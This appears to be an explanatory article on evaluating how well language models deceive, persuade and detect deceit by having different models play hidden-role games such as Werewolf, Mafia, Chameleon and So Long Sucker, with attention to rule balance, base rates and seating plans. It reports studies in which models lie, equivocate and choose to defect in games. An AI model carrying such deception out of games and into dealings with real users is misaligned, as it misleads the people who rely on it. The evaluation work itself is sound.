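# Measuring deception and persuasion in language models through games between different models

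## Hidden-role games and what they are used to measure

In a hidden-role game, some players secretly work against the rest, and the group talks and votes to find them. The classic example is Werewolf, also known as Mafia. The secret players form the deceiver side, a minority that wins by staying undetected. The other players form the majority side and do not know whom to trust. Since 2023, researchers have had language models play these games and used the results to judge how well each model deceives, persuades, and spots deceit in others.

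Hidden-role games are appealing partly because their rules determine the winner. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) points out that most social interaction has no objectively right answer, so evaluators often fall back on a second language model as judge, which is costly and subjective. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's safety argument for using Werewolf, which is that the game tests whether a model can detect manipulation and whether it can deceive, without the stakes of real deployment.

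### Agents and backend models

A language agent is a program that prompts a language model for an action at each turn and carries it out. In *Werewolf Arena* (2024), a tournament between Gemini and GPT models, each agent has a list of permitted actions (debating, voting, bidding for the next turn to speak), a prompt template for each action, and a memory that holds game events and the agent's summaries of past rounds. The backend model, a term similar to "backend LLM" in *CaM-Wolf* (2026), is the language model that produces the player's words and choices. Engineers call the rest of the program the harness.

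The harness alone can change the result. Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, kept the backend model fixed in a Minecraft version of the game Among Us and replaced the impostors' full map with a first-person view. The impostors then made no kills in ten games, and GPT-4.1-mini's win rate as impostor fell from 40% to zero. Ten games is a very small sample, but a drop to no kills is hard to explain by chance. A tournament that compares models therefore has to give them all the same harness, and its ranking applies only to those models in that harness.

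A seat is one player's place in a game, with its name, role and speaking position. A game is self-play when one model controls every seat, and mixed-agent when at least two different backend models play.

### Deception and persuasion

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, define persuasion as influencing an agent by appealing to its thinking or decision-making, in a way that it could in principle resist. They define deception more narrowly, as influence that works by causing a false belief. This is still broader than everyday usage because it does not require an intention to mislead. They chose this definition partly because it is unsettled whether language models have intentions. *Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023), the first study of this kind to pit several GPT models against each other, defines deception in nearly the same way, as behaviour that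 systematically causes others to adopt false beliefs.

Neither definition mentions lying. In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) define a lie as an intentionally false statement, and deception as any statement or action, true or false, that aims to mislead for advantage. Steering the conversation towards a true but irrelevant fact therefore counts as deception but not as a lie. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski (2026) found across 1,100 games that deception mostly took the form of equivocation and less often outright lies, so a score that counted only false statements would miss most of the deception.

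In these studies, persuasion means changing what other players believe or how they vote, whether honestly or through deception. For example, a villager who convinces the group to vote out a real werewolf has persuaded them without deceiving anyone. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) distinguishes persuasion from the skill of inferring hidden roles. It defines an agent as having social influence if its messages change later group decisions, such as votes.

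### The main families of game

Werewolf and Mafia alternate between night, when the werewolves secretly kill someone, and day, when the survivors argue and vote out a suspect. Some of the players who aren't werewolves may have special powers. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-player version in which a Seer learns one player's role each night and a Doctor can protect one player from the kill. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) shrinks the game to four players and a single day, so the outcome depends on one argument between a mafioso, a detective who knows the truth and a villager who knows nothing.

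In Among Us, players also move around a map and have tasks to do. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's text version has five crewmates, who complete tasks, and two impostors, who pretend to do the same and kill crewmates when they can. A player who finds a body or calls an emergency meeting starts a discussion and a vote. Crewmates can also win by finishing their tasks, so they can win without identifying an impostor. O'Gara's *Hoodwinked* is a similar game in which innocent players search a locked house for a key while one killer hunts them.

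Some word games have hidden roles but no killing. In Who Is the Spy, which *Leveraging Word Guessing Games to Assess the Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2023) adapted for models, most players receive one word and the spies receive a similar one. Everyone describes their word, then everyone votes. Players see only their own word, so a spy first has to work out that it is the spy. *Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026) uses six players, including one spy, and word pairs as similar as "Ethics" and "Morality". In the Chameleon, one player knows only a list of possible words, while the others know which one is secret. Each player says a single related word, and a chameleon whom the group catches can still win by guessing the secret word. Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025), in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, note that the chameleon never has to lie because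 being vague is enough. The chameleon also knows less than everyone else, so the usual description of the deceivers as an "informed minority" doesn't fit this game.

Survivor-style games remove the secret teams as well. In *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026), seven players talk in private, make public pitches and vote one player out in each of five rounds. The eliminated players then choose the winner from the last two. Players have no hidden role to conceal, so the game tests persuasion more directly than deception. It also penalizes careless betrayal, because players who were betrayed and eliminated help choose the winner.

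### An invented game, vote by vote

The following small game is made up. Three backend models, X, Y and Z, control two players each. Ana (model X) and Ben (model Y) are werewolves and know each other's role. Cal, Dee, Eli and Fay are villagers without special powers. Each night the werewolves kill a villager. Each day every survivor speaks once, then all vote at the same moment; the player with the most votes leaves and reveals their role, and a tie removes nobody. The villagers win when both werewolves are gone. The werewolves win as soon as the villagers no longer outnumber them. ("Ana argues" is shorthand: model X, running with Ana's role and memory, generates an argument.)

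On the first night the werewolves kill Dee, who has not yet spoken. In the morning Ben speaks first and calls Fay suspiciously quiet. Eli replies that nobody except Ben has had a turn yet, so Fay has had no chance to speak. Ana can see that Ben will be voted out and sides with Eli. Cal and Fay agree. Ben is eliminated with four votes and turns out to be a werewolf.

On the second night Ana kills Eli, leaving Ana, Cal and Fay. Ana truthfully reminds Cal who turned on Ben before Cal or Fay had spoken, then falsely suggests that Ben attacked Fay to make a fellow werewolf look innocent. Fay protests and accuses Ana. Cal votes with Ana to eliminate Fay, which leaves one werewolf and one villager, so the werewolves win.

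| Player | Backend model | Role | Day 1 vote | Day 2 vote | Votes received | Voting rounds alive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | X | Werewolf | Ben | Fay | 1 | 2 | Won |
| Ben | Y | Werewolf | Fay | out | 4 | 1 | Won |
| Cal | X | Villager | Ben | Fay | 0 | 2 | Lost |
| Dee | Y | Villager | dead | dead | 0 | 0 | Lost |
| Eli | Z | Villager | Ben | dead | 0 | 1 | Lost |
| Fay | Z | Villager | Ben | Ana | 3 | 2 | Lost |

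Models X and Y are tied on wins, since each won its werewolf seat and lost its villager seat. But Ben, model Y's werewolf, blundered in the first sentence of the game, and every other surviving player voted against him. Model Y won as a werewolf because of Ana. Model Z has no wins, but it never held a werewolf seat, so we can't tell from this game how well it deceives. This is why researchers prefer a role win rate, the share of games a model wins when it holds a given role.

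Of the two werewolves, Ana received one vote in two voting rounds and Ben received four in one. *CaM-Wolf* reports a similar measure, the average number of votes an agent receives per game. Dividing by voting rounds is safer, because a player who dies early has fewer chances to attract votes. By model, X received one vote over four rounds, Y received four votes over one round, and Z received three votes over three rounds.

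Those rounds are a participation count, meaning the number of games, role assignments, voting rounds or speaking turns a model had. These counts are needed to interpret wins and losses. Dee's row, for example, records a loss for model Y in which Y generated no speech and cast no vote. Counts also matter when models play many games. Murphy lists 77 wins for GPT-5.2 and 68 for GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.2 played 249 games and GPT-5.5 played 152, so GPT-5.5 won a larger share of its games (45% against 31%).

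### Why researchers mix the models

Cal cast the deciding vote, and Cal and Ana both run on model X. The vote alone can't show whether model X is good at deceiving or easy to deceive. Every vote in self-play has this problem, so a high win rate for the deceiver side may come from skilled deceivers or from gullible opponents.

O'Gara's results show that self-play can be a badly misleading measure of how well a model deceives. GPT-3.5 was a better killer than GPT-3 Ada, the weakest model on standard academic benchmarks, when both faced the same innocents, but self-play ranked them the other way. When one model filled every seat, the players banished the killer in 32% of games with Ada and 43% with GPT-3.5. Ada killers did better in self-play because Ada innocents were worse at catching killers. GPT-3.5 innocents banished an Ada killer in 72% of games and a GPT-3.5 killer in 43%, while Ada innocents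 banished them in 32% and 14%. GPT-3 Curie and GPT-4 innocents also banished Ada killers more often than GPT-3.5 killers. Each pairing had only 50 or 100 games, so the percentages are rough, but GPT-3.5 was the better killer against all four sets of innocents.

Even in a game between different models, a deceiver can win because its opponent plays badly. Costa and Vicente reproduce a game in which the detective, played by GPT-5 Mini, correctly names the mafioso in its first message. The villager, played by Claude Sonnet 4, writes that it leans towards believing this but then votes against the detective, and the mafia wins. Claude Sonnet 4 voted correctly in 50.6% of its games as villager, which is about chance, so beating it is weak evidence of a mafioso's skill. Mixing models does, however, pair each deceiver with several opponents and each opponent with several deceivers.

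Self-play can expose a weakness when its results can be compared with an outside benchmark. Karabag and colleagues calculated that in a four-player Chameleon game with 16 possible words, the majority side could win 23% of the time by ignoring the secret word and always voting for the first player. GPT-5 players won 0% of games against a GPT-5 chameleon. They identified the chameleon in 64% of games but still lost those games because their clues had revealed the word. This shows a weakness in the majority's play, whatever the chameleon's skill.

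### Base rates and uncertainty

Self-play is better used to measure how much the rules favor each side. The base rate is how often a side wins when the same model plays both sides. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues put Gemini 3 Pro Preview in all eight Werewolf seats for 500 games under standard rules, and the villagers won 73.4%. A model that won 70% of its villager games under those rules would be slightly below the base rate, even though 70% sounds high. After the team changed the rules, the villagers won 56.7%. The team acknowledges that the base rate still depends somewhat on which model plays, so it is a reference point rather than a fixed property of the rules.

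The 56.7% is also an estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.3 percentage points either way, or roughly 52% to 61%. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed so that, if the whole experiment were repeated many times, 95% of the ranges computed would contain the true value. This one excludes 50%, so the revised game still favours the villagers a little, at least when this model plays it. Playing more games makes the range narrower (the formula comes later). *Werewolf Arena* called its game balanced because nearly all models won 40–60% of their self-play games on each side, but each model played only five such games. Winning 40–60% of five games means winning two or three, which would often happen even in a quite lopsided game.

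Many teams use the bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in complicated scores. They draw recorded games at random, returning each to the pool before the next draw, until the new list is as long as the original. Some games appear more than once and others not at all. They recompute the score from this list, then repeat the procedure perhaps a thousand times. The spread of the recomputed scores shows how much the result depends on which games happened to occur. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso did this 1,000 times with 2,054 games and reported 90% intervals, which are narrower than 95% intervals from the same data. Each draw should take a whole game rather than individual votes. The eight votes in the invented game all grew out of the same few speeches, so treating them as independent would make the result look more certain than it is.

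### Capability and propensity

Capability is whether a model can deceive when the game requires it, while propensity is whether it deceives without being told to. Nearly every tournament in this field assigns roles, so a model given the werewolf role has in effect been told to deceive. Its results are therefore evidence only of its capability.

In *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026), each player secretly chooses at the start of a mission whether to be a cooperator or a defector, who sabotages the group while avoiding suspicion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose to cooperate 95% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 20%. Yet when Claude did defect, it was the most successful defector of the twelve models. A tournament that assigned the roles would have ranked Claude first at deception without showing that it rarely chose to defect.

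Even this is a limited test of propensity, because the rules of *LieCraft* describe the defector role and award points for it. Choosing that role is different from deceiving a user who never mentioned a game. A model's readiness to deceive in a game may also be a poor guide to its readiness elsewhere, since framing affected the results. Claude's cooperation rate was 76% in the fantasy theme, the most obviously game-like of the ten, and 100% in themes such as hospital care and parenting.

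## Choosing a game and balancing its rules

Werewolf has no standard rules, so two research teams can run it and measure different things. The number of players, the voting procedure and the treatment of garbled answers all affect how often each side wins, and they can affect which model ranks highest.

Kaggle Game Arena illustrates these choices well because its team published an experiment on its own rules. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, and Google DeepMind built it for models to play each other at chess, poker and Werewolf. In a September 2026 report, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used 31,472 Werewolf games to rank eight models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, with a method that rates each role separately. Each game had two werewolves, a Seer, a Doctor and four ordinary villagers.

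### Players and deceivers

To see what the numbers alone do, imagine that everyone votes at random. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies*, used this blind game as a yardstick for 7,416 games of Mafia between copies of Claude Haiku 4.5. Suppose n players are alive in the morning and m of them are mafia. A random vote removes a mafioso with probability m/n. That night the mafia kill a citizen, so the next morning starts with two fewer players. If W(n, m) is the mafia's chance of winning from such a morning, then

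W(n, m) = (m/n) × W(n − 2, m − 1) + (1 − m/n) × W(n − 2, m)

where W is 0 once the mafia are gone and 1 once they outnumber the citizens. For eight players the formula gives the mafia a 27% chance with one member, 55% with two and 78% with three, so two is the only reasonable number. Bigger games need proportionally fewer deceivers. Huang and Xiao calculate that the blind game is even when the mafia number about 0.65√n, so quadrupling the players only doubles the mafia.

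Small differences in the rules can change these figures a lot. The blind game above starts with a day, and the mafia win only when they outnumber the citizens. Game Arena starts with a night, and its werewolves win as soon as the numbers are equal. In an eight-player game with no special roles, those two changes raise the deceivers' calculated chance of winning from 55% to 77%.

The number of players also affects how easily researchers can trace a win to a particular model. This is easiest in a small game such as Mini-Mafia, Costa and Vicente's four-player version, but no player there has to keep up a lie over several game days. A werewolf in Game Arena may have to, but it shares the result with a partner, which makes a win harder to attribute. Very large games can exceed a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Huang and Xiao could not fit the whole discussion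 from a 70-player game into theirs.

### Special roles and the Game Arena experiment

Some designers leave special roles out. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) uses ten players, two of them mafia, with no powers beyond the mafia's night kill, so that strategy has to depend on conversation. By contrast, *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026) describes a 12-player Chinese competition in which a hunter who dies can shoot another player, and the players elect a sheriff whose vote counts twice. Powers like these make the game richer but also create ways to win that have little to do with persuasion.

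Game Arena ran into this problem in pilot games. Under standard rules, the Seer announced its role immediately and the Doctor protected it every night, so the werewolves could not kill the Seer, who could report a new result each morning. To stop this, the werewolves had to find and kill the Doctor or persuade the village not to believe the Seer.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues measured the base rate under four sets of rules, using the same method each time. The rates of 73.4% and 56.7% given earlier are the first and last of the four. The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals.

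| Rules | First speaker and voter | Tied vote | Doctor can protect itself | Doctor can protect the same player two nights running | Majority win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Random | A random tied player leaves | Yes | Yes | 73.4% ± 3.9 |
| No self-protection | Random | A random tied player leaves | No | Yes | 72.4% ± 3.9 |
| Fixed order | Always the same | Nobody leaves | No | Yes | 60.6% ± 4.3 |
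| Balanced | Rotates | Nobody leaves | No | No | 56.7% ± 4.3 |

Stopping the Doctor from protecting itself had almost no effect. The big drop, 11.8 points, came when the team changed the order of play and the tie rule together, so we can't tell which change caused it. The tie rule is a plausible cause, because when a tied vote removes nobody, the villagers waste a day and the werewolves still get their next kill.

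The ban on protecting the same player two nights in a row is the most direct counter to the Seer–Doctor strategy, because it forces the Doctor to leave the Seer unprotected every other night. But the step that introduced it lowered the win rate by only 3.9 points, with a margin of error of about 6 points at 500 games on each side. That step also changed the order of play, so the ban's own effect is unclear. The full set of rule changes clearly worked, but a team that wants to use only one of them should test it separately.

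Balance also depends on which model is playing. Costa and Vicente had five models each play 100 games of Mini-Mafia against themselves under identical rules. In their raw counts, the mafia won 8% of games with Grok 3 Mini in every role, 30% with DeepSeek V3.1, 35% with GPT-5 Mini, 37% with GPT-4.1 Mini and 54% with Mistral 7B. Rules that look fair when tested only with Mistral can therefore leave the mafia little chance when Grok plays.

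A team should therefore measure the base rate with several models and publish all the results. The base rate need not be exactly 50%, since a fair comparison is between one model's record as werewolf and another's. But extreme base rates are a problem, because when a role wins nine games in ten, there is almost no room to distinguish an excellent deceiver from an adequate one. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a NeurIPS 2025 competition that included a six-player Mafia game. One team raised its win rate as villager from 16% to 60%, while its win rate as mafia stayed between 88% and 96%.

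### Ties, ballots and the roles of the dead

Games handle tied votes differently. Game Arena removes nobody, while Mini-Mafia removes one of the tied players at random. In one Mini-Mafia game that Costa and Vicente reproduce, the mafioso responds to a correct accusation by describing a dream about a red rose. The three survivors then each vote for a different person, and the random draw removes the mafioso, so the town wins by luck. *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (2025) uses a one-night version of Werewolf in which every tied player dies and the village wins if at least one of the dead is a werewolf. Villagers in that version can benefit from splitting their votes evenly between two suspects, which would be a mistake in Game Arena.

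The vote threshold for removing a player also matters. *WOLF* (2025) has the same eight roles as Game Arena but requires a majority. If seven survivors split their votes three, two and two, Game Arena removes the player with three votes and WOLF removes nobody.

Players can vote secretly and at the same time, as in Mini-Mafia, or one after another in public, as in Game Arena. Secret ballots are better for measuring persuasion, because each vote is a response to the discussion. With public ballots, a late voter may join the side that is already winning, and a werewolf can wait to see whether its partner will be voted out before voting against it. Public ballots create more chances for strategy, but a team that uses them has to rotate the voting order and record it.

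Publishing the votes afterwards gives the players evidence, though it may help the deceivers more. When Huang and Xiao removed all discussion, the citizens did worse than blind voting in six of the nine game sizes they tested. The mafia may have used the published votes to coordinate, or may have benefited from choosing whom to kill at night. The study did not separate these two explanations.

Designers also choose whether to reveal a player's role after death. Game Arena reveals it, while the game in *Even More Deception* (2026) never does. In the invented game earlier, Ana could cite her vote against Ben as evidence only because everyone had learned that he was a werewolf. If roles stay hidden, the survivors also never find out that a dead player lied about being the Seer. Deceiving well is therefore easier under those rules than in a game where a player's death can expose the lie.

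### Length and order of discussion

Published games limit discussion. *Even More Deception* allows eight speaking turns per day in total, Game Arena allows each player up to two, and Mini-Mafia allows two messages of at most 200 characters. Costa and Vicente tested whether more discussion changes their deception scores by comparing two rounds with eight, using a 12-word prompt both times. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.6 ± 0.2, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement must be chance, but a ranking from two-round games is at best a rough guide to eight-round games. Cutting the usual prompt from about 800 words to 12 changed the scores about as much (a correlation of 0.5 ± 0.2).

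The order of speaking may matter more than the amount. Huang and Xiao compared games in which players all wrote statements simultaneously with games in which they took turns and could read earlier statements. Simultaneous statements helped the citizens more in seven of nine game sizes. The gap was clearest in landslide votes, which fell on a mafioso 2.53 times as often as chance after simultaneous statements but only 1.08 times as often after turn-taking. Players who took turns tended to repeat accusations already made. The agents all used the same model and kept strategy notes between games, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a mixed tournament, although the difference also appeared when agents had no notes.

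A persuasion tournament can't abolish turns entirely, because players need to answer accusations. One compromise is to have all players give their opening statements at the same time, followed by a round of replies.

### Names and speaking positions

Win rates can differ by player name. Across 14,000 Mini-Mafia games, Costa and Vicente found that players named Bob won 55.96% and players named Diana 53.76%, a gap of 2.20 points. The gap has a standard error of 0.68 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 3.5 points. Comparing the best and worst of four names exaggerates the gap somewhat, but it is still too large to dismiss. Costa and Vicente also mention a mild advantage for male names, but that difference is 0.4 points, well within chance.

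Speaking last helped far more. Detectives won 71.69% of the games in which they spoke last, 7.10 points above their overall rate of 64.59%. Mafiosi gained 6.04 points and villagers gained nothing. These figures understate the effect, because the overall rate includes the games in which the player spoke last. Each of the three survivors spoke last in a third of games, so detectives must have won about 61% of the games in which they didn't speak last, nearly 11 points less than when they did. The mafia won 41% of games when the mafioso spoke last and 28% when the detective did.

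Designers can easily correct for the effects of names and speaking order by shuffling both before every game, or by rotating them so that each model gets each position equally often. Shuffling is usually enough. In 100 games with a random order, a detective would speak last about 33 times, give or take five, and speaking last in five extra games would add only half a percentage point to its win rate. Rotation removes that error. However, if only the first speaker rotates, each player still speaks after the same neighbour all game, so the seating should change between games too.

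Some rules make this harder. In the competition that *Tells of a Lying Machine* analyses, the elected sheriff chooses the direction in which players speak, so a model that wins the election gains some control over who speaks last.

### Invalid answers

Models sometimes vote for a dead player or reply in a format the program cannot read, and such errors are common enough to distort a ranking. In the final stage of the *MINDGAMES* competition, 444 of 882 Mafia games (50.3%) contained at least one error. Most of the errors were invalid moves, and 45 were attempts to protect a player who was already dead. A few models produced an unusually large share of the errors. The organizers concluded that the ranking partly rewarded agents for surviving other players' mistakes.

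Game Arena lets a model retry a few times before it forfeits its turn. Mini-Mafia replaces an unreadable vote with a random valid one, and an unreadable message with a notice that the player stayed silent. Silence can look suspicious to the other players, and a random vote can look like poor judgement. A Mini-Mafia villager chooses between two people, so a model whose votes always failed would still be right half the time. Failed votes might therefore account for part of Claude Sonnet 4's near-chance record as villager, but measuring how much would require a count of failed replies.

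The fairest approach is to give every model the same small number of retries after an invalid response, then treat the decision as an abstention and log it as a failure. The team should publish each model's failures per decision and calculate the ranking both with and without the affected games. Deleting those games would introduce its own bias, because long games give models more chances to make an error and would therefore be deleted more often.

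### How the game can reverse a ranking

In Game Arena's results, Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first in Werewolf but eighth of ten in poker, where GPT-5.2 came first. Each model played about 180,000 hands of poker, so luck doesn't explain the poker ranking. But poker involves no conversation, so it would be surprising if the two rankings matched.

A study of So Long Sucker reports a reversal within a single game, which is more worrying. John Nash and three other game theorists designed the game in 1950. Four players put coloured chips on piles and capture a pile by matching the colour of the chip below. A player who runs out of chips must ask the others for more or drop out. Only the last survivor wins, so every alliance has to end in betrayal, although nobody has a hidden role.

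*We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* (2026) covers 162 games, including 16 in which Gemini 3 Flash played only against itself. In short games, with three chips each, GPT-OSS 120B won 67% and Gemini won 9%. For long games, with seven chips each, the article gives 10% for GPT-OSS and 90% for Gemini. But fuller results in Apart Research's *Deception Scales* show that the short games in this comparison were silent, while the long ones allowed chat.

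| Model | Short, silent | Long, silent | Short, with chat | Long, with chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.3% | 70.0% | 34.9% | 90.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67.4% | 20.0% | 32.6% | 10.0% |

The two models' order still reverses between short and long silent games. With chat, they were about level in short games and far apart in long ones. *SLS-Bench v1* (2026), the project's leaderboard, bases its silent figures on 43 short games and only ten long ones, and its author calls the rankings "not rigorous". Gemini won seven of the ten long silent games, which fits a true win rate anywhere from about 40% to 90%. Even 40% is far above its rate in short silent games, so game length probably did affect the results. The article's explanation, that Gemini's manipulation becomes more effective over time, is much less certain, because the clearest reversal happened when the models could not talk.

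A later version of *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* adds 605 games in which one person faced three models. The people won 88.4% of these games, and an equal split of the remaining 11.6% would give each model about 3.9%. Gemini 3 Flash won 3.7%, close to that share, though the article treats this as the collapse of Gemini's deception. We can learn a lot about the human players from this result, but very little about how Gemini compares with other models.

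### What to fix and publish before the first game

A team that publishes its rules in advance cannot adjust them after seeing which model benefits. The published plan should include:

- **Players:** the number on each side, every special power and its limits, whether play starts by day or night, and the exact winning condition.
- **Votes:** whether ballots are secret, the voting order if they are not, the number of votes needed to remove someone, and the tie rule for both day and night.
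- **Information:** whether survivors learn dead players' roles and who voted for whom.
- **Discussion:** the number of turns, the length limit, and whether players write simultaneously or in sequence.
- **Seats:** the list of neutral names, the method for shuffling or rotating names and positions, and the random seeds.
- **Invalid answers:** the number of retries, what replaces a failed message, vote or night action, and how the ranking will treat affected games.
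- **Harness:** the code, the full prompts, and the exact version and settings of every model.
- **Base rates:** self-play results under the final rules for at least three quite different models, with the number of games and a confidence interval for each.

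## Deciding which models play together

Once a team has fixed the rules, it has to decide which model plays each role, and this choice can change scores a great deal. In Karabag and colleagues' Chameleon games, GPT-5 players caught a GPT-5 chameleon 64% of the time, but Qwen3 32B players caught one only 23% of the time, slightly less often than random voting would.

Most published tournaments use one of four seating plans, or a mixture of them.

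### One tested model among fixed opponents

The cheapest plan is to give every tested model the same opponents. *MAgÏC* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 as the opponent every time in two three-player word games, Chameleon and Undercover (also called Who Is the Spy). Each tested model played both sides.

| Chameleon game | Chameleon | Second player | Third player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing deception | Tested model | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
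| Testing detection | GPT-4 | Tested model | Tested model |

Each word game had 20 settings, each specifying a topic, a secret word and the deceiver's seat. The benchmark also included a cost-sharing negotiation, a prisoner's dilemma and a public-goods game, with 21 settings each. Average win rates over all seven roles ranged from 26.5% for Llama-2-70B to 62.1% for OpenAI's o1. Only two of those roles involve hiding from a group, and on the separate deception score GPT-3.5-turbo came first with 77.5, followed by GPT-4 with 75.0, while o1 scored 65.0. The gap between the top two is one game out of 40 played as deceiver, which is too small to separate them.

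To balance the word games, the team also ran 200 games with GPT-4 as every player and kept the topics that gave the two sides the most equal chances. That is at most ten games for each of 20 topics, so some topics may have looked balanced by luck, and the chosen topics may not be balanced for other models.

This plan can show which of two models does better against GPT-4, but it can't distinguish general skill at deception from a knack for fooling GPT-4 in particular. LLMArena, an earlier benchmark listed by He and colleagues, tested models against GPT-3.5, and SpyGame, the framework in *Leveraging Word Guessing Games*, also relies on fixed opponents. Once every new model beats the old opponent nearly every time, the scores bunch together at the top and no longer separate the models. If a company withdraws the opponent, nobody can add a comparable score.

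*MINDGAMES* offers a partial remedy. Its organizers released a frozen set of opponents, chosen from high-ranking competition entries that caused few errors, along with a fixed schedule that balances the roles. A new agent plays at least 50 games of Mafia against them. Using several opponents makes the score less dependent on one model's quirks. The entries come from a division limited to open-weight models with fewer than 9 billion parameters, so anyone can keep a copy and run it indefinitely. But small models are weak opponents, and a leading model may soon beat them too easily for the result to be informative.

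### One deceiver at a table of copies

Karabag and colleagues had one chameleon play against three copies of a single model. They ran 100 games per match-up, drawing the word list, secret word and speaking order at random. They tested six models as the three other players, first against a chameleon running on the same model and then against GPT-5 as the chameleon.

| Match-up | Chameleon | The three other players |
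|---|---|---|
| Same model | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| Outside deceiver | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |

Holding the table constant isolates the deceiver. These are the shares of games in which the table identified the chameleon:

| Model at the table | Chameleon from the same model | GPT-5 as chameleon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44% | 29% |
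| Qwen3 32B | 38% | 23% |

With 100 games in each cell, the margin of error on a single comparison is about 14 points, so the smallest of these gaps could be chance. But all five favor GPT-5, which is good evidence that it hides better than the other models. The evidence is more convincing because copies of one model tend to think and write alike, which should have made GPT-5, as the outsider, easier to spot.

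The deceiver is the same in every row of the last column, so reading down it compares the tables. In this study, players who agreed on who the chameleon was must have reached that conclusion separately, because the rules left out discussion and everyone voted at the same time. In a game with discussion, the column couldn't show whether one player had noticed the chameleon and persuaded the others. The study tried only GPT-5 as an outside chameleon, so it can't rank all six models as deceivers. That would take all 36 combinations of chameleon and table, and the team ran 11. Some match-ups also had fewer than 100 usable games, with up to 17% invalid, mainly because a model's reasoning exceeded the length limit.

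### One model per side

When a game has several deceivers, one model can play all of them while another model plays all the other players. When there is only one deceiver, this is the same as the previous plan.

| Game | Two werewolves | Seer, Doctor and four villagers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4 |
| 2 | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |

Whole-side play is popular because every game has one winning model and one losing model. *WereWolf-Plus* (2025) used it with Doubao, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, playing ten games per configuration. *SocialGym* (He et al.) used it for its six hidden-role games. Each of its ten models played every other model six times in each game, three times on each side.

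*Werewolf Arena*, which a Google Research team published in July 2024, is an early example that used models now long out of date. Its game had the same eight roles as Game Arena. The program drew players' names from a pool of 17 and shuffled their order on each ballot, because earlier work had found that models tend to pick the first or last option.

Players had to bid for the right to speak. A day's debate had eight turns, and before each one the players chose a number from 0 to 4:

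| Bid | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | I would rather listen for now |
| 1 | I have some general thoughts |
| 2 | I have something important and specific to add |
| 3 | I urgently need to speak next |
| 4 | Someone has addressed me and I have to answer |

The highest bidder spoke. A random draw broke ties, with better odds for anyone the last speaker had mentioned, so an accused player could usually reply. In one game, the Seer exposed a werewolf named Ginger. Ginger and the other werewolf, Jackson, both bid 4, while everyone else bid 0 or 2. Bidding makes timing part of the test, and timing probably mattered. The team took a nonbinding vote after every speech, and a majority usually formed between the second and fifth speeches.

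To show the value of talking, the team also simulated 100,000 games without any discussion, and the villagers won 1.2% of them. The rate was so low largely because the simulated players voted at random and removing someone took an absolute majority, which random votes seldom produce. In a second simulation, the Seer announced every werewolf it found and everyone believed it. The team reported a 100% win rate for the villagers, but that can't be right for the simulation as published, because its werewolves can kill the Seer on the first night.

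The tournament had two phases. In the first, three Gemini models played one another, and so did three GPT models, with ten games per pair (five on each side) and five self-play games per model. Gemini 1.5 Pro consistently beat Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash, while GPT-4 was only slightly ahead of GPT-4o. In the second, the two leaders played a ten-game final, in which Gemini 1.5 Pro did better overall, especially as the villagers. The tournament totaled 100 games, and the team acknowledges that ten games per pair may be too few for reliable results. Only the final matched a Gemini model against a GPT model, so the results don't show whether, for example, Gemini Flash was better than GPT-3.5.

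The team attributes the final result to GPT-4 talking too much, in an indirect, wordy style that made the Gemini villagers suspicious. GPT-4's werewolves spoke 3.13 times per round and Gemini's 1.75 times. GPT-4's villagers also spoke more than Gemini's, 6.25 times against 4.86. These two gaps aren't independent, because each debate had eight turns and the villagers took the turns that the opposing werewolves didn't (3.13 + 4.86 and 1.75 + 6.25 both come to about eight). The figures could equally result from a talkative GPT-4 or a quiet Gemini.

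A more serious problem is that both models seemed able to recognize each other's writing. When each side runs on a different model, a player who can tell the two styles apart can identify the werewolves without catching anyone in a lie. A villager win may then reflect this recognition more than skill at detecting deceit.

Games in which one model plays a whole side also don't test how it works with teammates that run on other models. *Werewolf Arena* reports that when a Seer exposed a werewolf, villagers believed GPT-4o Seers about 91% of the time and GPT-3.5 Seers 20% of the time. But in every game, the villagers ran on the same model as the Seer. GPT-4o Seers may have been more persuasive, or GPT-4o villagers may have been more inclined to trust a Seer that sounded like them.

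### Every seat filled at random

The last plan draws a model for each seat from a pool. A model can face copies of itself, or hold several seats on the same side. Here is an invented draw from eight models, A to H:

| Game | Werewolves | Seer | Doctor | Villagers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, F | C | H | B, D, F, G |
| 2 | E, B | A | D | A, C, G, H |
| 3 | C, H | F | B | A, D, E, G |

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran the Werewolf games in Game Arena with mixed tables of this kind. Mixing the models addresses both weaknesses of whole-side play. Writing style doesn't give away a player's side, because every model appears on both sides. Models also have to persuade and cooperate with players that reason differently, which is closer to what most people mean by persuasion.

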